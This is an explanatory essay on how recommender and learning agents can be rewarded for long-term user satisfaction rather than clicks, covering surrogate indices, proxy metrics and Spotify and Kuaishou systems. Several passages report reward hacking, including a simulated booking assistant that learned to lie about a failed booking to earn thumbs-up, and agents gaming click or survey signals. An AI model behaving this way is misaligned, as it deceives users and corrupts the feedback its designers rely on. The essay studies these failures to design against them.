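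In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce the chatbot equivalent of clickbait, answers that please at first and disappoint later. It would help reduce answers that bring people back compulsively only if OpenAI measures satisfaction by something other than whether people come back.

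### Can experience correct the reward?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, including what happens after they act. Today's language models have learned mostly from human writing, examples and preferences. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which announces a talk by Sutton, describes the new agents as learning from their own interactions and observations.

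An agent that learns from experience needs a reward, and some signals from the outside world are easier for it to manipulate than others. Whether a bridge stands or falls doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A like is just as real and as easy to record, but it comes from a person whom the agent can mislead. With more experience, the agent gets better at getting likes, but it cannot learn from that experience that likes were the wrong thing to pursue.

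Byrnes's warning that agents will learn to avoid being caught lying applies to agents rewarded for clicks. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do this in simulation, because it got a thumbs-up when it lied but not when it reported the error honestly.

Rewarding the agent over a longer period would probably discourage lies that users later discover. If the agent's reward continued until the trip, the traveller with no ticket would give it a very low rating, and the agent would learn to report the failure. The longer period would not help a user who never learns that the advice was bad, or one who feels worse after every conversation but opens the app again the next night.

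## How can clicks inform an agent without becoming its goal?

Clicks can inform an agent without becoming its goal if the designer uses them only to predict a later outcome, such as whether readers are still satisfied in six months. The designer rewards the agent for the predicted outcome and corrects the prediction as real outcomes come in. If clicks stop leading to satisfaction, the agent stops getting rewarded for them. Similarly, Wolfe's chimpanzees would have lost interest in white chips once they could no longer exchange them for grapes.

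### Predicting an outcome that takes too long to measure

Researchers running a cancer trial often can't wait to see how long patients live, so they measure tumour size instead. They call such a short-term measure a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one prediction.

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that randomly gives people an old policy or a new one and records their surrogates, such as clicks, but ends before anyone knows the outcome. The other comes from earlier users, for whom both the surrogates and the eventual outcome are known. The calculation has three steps:

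1. In the earlier data, find the average outcome Y among people with each combination of surrogates s and background characteristics x. This average is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Look up the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index under the old policy from the average under the new one.

The result equals the new policy's true average effect if three assumptions hold. Who gets which policy must depend only on chance or on characteristics the researchers know. The surrogates must predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data. And the policy must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, with nothing unmeasured influencing both the surrogates and the outcome. This last assumption, called surrogacy, means that once you know someone's surrogates and background, knowing their policy would not improve your prediction of the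 outcome.

A surrogate index is a kind of value, since it is the expected outcome given what has happened so far. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare surrogacy to the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results they already had. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and then faded, so an estimate based only on employment in the first six quarters was 11.7 points. A surrogate index based on those six quarters gave 6.1 points, because it used data from three other places on how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment. With only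 one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points.

The close match depends on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The people in the other three places were also not fully comparable to those in Riverside, although the discrepancy was only about one point.

### Clicks that arrive by another route

Suppose a news site's old data show that each extra daily click is associated with two extra minutes of reading and a satisfaction score 0.5 points higher six months later. An index based on clicks alone gives each click a weight of 0.5. An index that also includes reading time gives each click a weight of 0.1 and each minute a weight of 0.2. Both indexes give an ordinary click the same value, since 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. The site then tries three new policies, each of which adds two clicks a day.

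| New policy | Change in minutes | Predicted from clicks | Predicted from clicks and minutes | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better articles | +4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Bait headlines | −3 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Compulsive feed | +4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Clickbait gets clicks without the reading that used to come with them, so the first index is wrong by 1.4. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with a clickbait advertisement and recommend adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate. This corrects the problem for clickbait, but neither surrogate measures the harm that the compulsive feed does to readers.

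More data of the same kind would not reveal the error. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when one data set lacks the outcome and the other lacks the policy. Finding the error requires running the new policy long enough to observe the outcome.

The method is also harder to apply to recommenders than to job training, because a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting people after the site has measured their clicks, whereas a training course ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that previous studies usually estimated the long-term effects of short-term treatments, and proposes a version of the method for long-term treatments.

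### How often do short-term results mislead?

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely hurt in the long run. In many cases, it was hard to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than the short-run version of the same outcome.

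Content quality was one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, and removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to show ads had the largest effect. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

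So the rule seems to fail in exactly the case where a click-rewarded agent would do the most damage. The rule rests mostly on the experience of people who work for platforms. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce and platforms tend to stop experiments early when the results look very good or very bad.

Netflix published one of the larger checks, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which covers 200 tests. A surrogate index agreed with the measured two-month result about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant effect. However, about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have agreed that often. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched using the index, and it would have missed about a third of the changes worth launching.

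Google researchers have studied which short-term measure to use in the first place. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a proxy by how closely its measured effect tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + N/V)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. N is the chance variation in the measured effect on the proxy, and V is how much the true effects on it vary from one experiment to another. Suppose clicks have an r of 0.5 and an N/V of 0.25, while return visits have an r of 0.9 but are much noisier, with an N/V of 8. Clicks then score 0.45 and return visits 0.30. With a hundred times as many users, N/V is a hundredth as large, and clicks score 0.50 and return visits 0.87.

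A platform that runs thousands of small tests therefore has a sound statistical reason to judge them by clicks, even if it knows clicks are a poor guide to what it wants. Tripuraneni and colleagues built their proxies from 307 past tests of one recommender and assumed that new tests would resemble old ones. Clickbait would break that assumption if none of the past tests had tried it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines the proxy with the long-term measure, and gives the proxy more weight the better it has tracked that measure in past experiments.

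### Spotify and Kuaishou

Spotify used to recommend whichever new podcast a listener was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues replaced this with a score that also counts what happens next:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of later listening)

The expected days come from people who discovered the same show earlier and cover roughly the next two months. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected days scores 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and nine expected days scores 0.6, so Spotify recommends the second, although fewer people will click on it.

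In one test, each listener got a single recommendation on the app's home screen. The four policies tested picked the same show for 37% of listeners. Among the rest, the long-term score led to fewer first listens than the old policy but 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days. Some of those minutes may have replaced listening to other shows. A nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations is more informative on this point because it measured all podcast listening on the app, which was 1.7% higher in the eighth week.

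The score assumes that a show leads to the same later listening whether someone finds it through a recommendation or a search. Maystre and colleagues checked this, and their predictions closely matched what listeners did. Waiting two months for each outcome is still slow. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) predict the two-month outcome from the feedback received so far. They report that, in a live test, this worked better than either using short-term proxies or waiting for the full result.

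Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, rewards its agent for bringing people back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu et al., 2023) describes an actor-critic agent that sets the weights on eight predictions, such as watch time and likes. The app uses the weighted total to pick six videos at a time. When a user leaves, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the time until the user's next visit.

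The time until a user returns is known only hours later and depends on much besides the videos, so Cai and colleagues also reward watch time and interactions directly. Unlike potential-based shaping, these rewards can change which policy is best, because they aren't changes in a potential. Likes and watch time help the agent learn about retention, but they are also still part of its goal.

After about 100 days, users with the new agent opened the app 0.45% more often than users whose weights came from an older search method. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Later gains at Kuaishou are similar or smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports 0.021% higher weekly retention, and *ConAlign* (2026) reports 0.069% more daily users, with an error range of 0.01% to 0.13%.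 On an app with 400 million daily users, 0.069% is about 276,000 people.

A gain for viewers can also hide a loss for creators. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer Kuaishou system that raised likes, follows, comments and shares by 9.6% to 29.2%. Views of videos with little or no history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. This drop could eventually hurt viewers too, if new creators give up.

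Retention is also a proxy. Cai and colleagues say it reflects user satisfaction, but in the example of the three news policies, the compulsive policy brought readers back slightly more often than the good one. A company may want retention for its own reasons. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a short-video platform's advertising revenue depends on how much people use the app. Retention may therefore be close to the true reward for the company, but for the user it is only a sign that the app might be worth using.

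*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several later signals because no single one captures long-term value to users. This makes it harder for an agent to earn a high reward by exploiting one signal. It helps less against compulsive use, which could raise all the behavioural signals together.

### Asking people

Surveys can help show whether users who keep coming back are satisfied. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends people personalised news. Each week, users get a short survey about things that clicks can't show, such as whether they feel the news meets their needs. The survey cycles through its topics every five weeks. The users are unpaid volunteers, so the researchers have to limit how much they ask.

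When few people answer a survey, the results are noisy, and the people who reply may not be typical. Suppose 500 of a site's 1,000 readers are satisfied, and 4% of the satisfied readers answer the survey but only 1% of the others do. The survey gets 20 good answers and 5 bad ones, which suggests that 80% of readers are satisfied. If a new policy annoys the unhappy readers so much that only one of them replies, the figure rises to 95%. An agent rewarded for survey results would learn to prefer that policy.

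The site could pay a random sample of readers to answer, including people who have stopped visiting. This would remove much of the bias, but it would not help with readers who sincerely like a feed that has narrowed their tastes. Since most readers will never answer, the site still has to predict satisfaction from clicks and other behaviour, and keep those predictions accurate.

### Refitting the prediction

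An index becomes less accurate when the policy changes what clicks predict. One workshop participant warned of teams that find a link between activity at seven days and at sixty, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. This raises short-term activity without strengthening the habit it used to indicate. Refitting the index on new outcomes would eventually reveal the problem, much as continued pairing with food maintains a secondary reinforcer's link to food.

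The correction comes late, so an agent that learns daily can exploit a mistake for two months if outcomes take sixty days to arrive. The correction can also be too coarse. In the news example, a click from better articles adds 0.5 to satisfaction and a click from bait subtracts 0.2. If the two kinds vary equally and the index can't tell them apart, refitting gives every click a weight of about 0.15, which still rewards bait too much and now rewards good articles too little.

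Fresh data from ordinary use can also mislead, because people with more free time both click more and stay longer. An index fitted to such data will attribute to clicks an effect that comes from free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement may then rise while retention falls, even if the short-term measures capture all of the policy's effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which estimates from ordinary data sometimes had the wrong sign.

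Experiments deal with this better, but to learn an index from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and each one withholds a possible improvement from some users. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this, but the workshop participants thought that even a few were worth running, because a platform can use them to check whether an existing index works.

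### Rewarding the change in the prediction

Even an accurate index can do harm if the agent receives it as reward at every step, because this conflates reward with value. Rewarding only the change in predicted satisfaction prevents this.

Spotify's full method works this way for familiar shows. Suppose a listener has an 80% chance of playing a favourite podcast today, and a recommendation would raise it to 85%. Playing it would raise their expected listening, including today, from 39 days to 41. The recommendation gets credit for 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 days. The new show from before gets 0.6, so Spotify should recommend that instead. A score based on total expected listening would have given the favourite 0.85 × 41, or about 35, for listening that was going to happen anyway.

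Maystre and colleagues had live results only for new shows, which hardly anyone would have found without a recommendation. For familiar shows, the platform has to know what people would have done without the recommendation, and it must sometimes withhold the recommendation to find out.

Rewarding changes in predicted satisfaction also doesn't correct errors in the prediction. Suppose predicted satisfaction rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after a run of bait headlines, and the reader later reports 0.2. The agent gains 0.5 and then loses 0.7, for a total of −0.2, which matches the change from the first prediction to the reader's report. But if the reader leaves without answering and the designer never replaces the last prediction with a real outcome, the agent keeps the 0.5.

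### Limiting what the agent can change

None of these measures stops an agent from making people easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues address this by penalising changes in users' preferences. Before deployment, they estimate how a policy would shift those preferences, then compare the result with users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both.

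The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, and nobody can check that model directly because preferences can't be observed. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing whether it predicts behaviour, but accurate predictions would only support the model, not prove it correct. The penalty also has drawbacks for users. Someone who would have come to love opera may never hear any, and someone whose tastes the platform has already narrowed will keep those narrow tastes. The penalty also doesn't prevent harms that don't change preferences, such as lost sleep.

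A designer can instead limit how far a new policy may move from one that has run long enough to show its effects. This guards against errors of any kind, including unforeseen ones, because most errors do serious damage only when the agent exploits them heavily. Suppose the tested policy shows bait 5% of the time, and the new one may show any kind of article at most twice as often. Readers will then see bait no more than 10% of the time, however much the index overrates it.

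The limit slows good changes just as much, and it preserves any flaws already in the tested policy. It also fails if the designer keeps moving the starting point. Four rounds of doubling take bait from 5% to 80%, so the designer has to wait for each new policy's long-term results before using it as the base for the next. Cai and colleagues include a softer limit, which discourages their agent from moving far from the policy that collected its data. They added it to keep training stable when rewards arrive late, and it would not by itself stop a gradual drift over many rounds.
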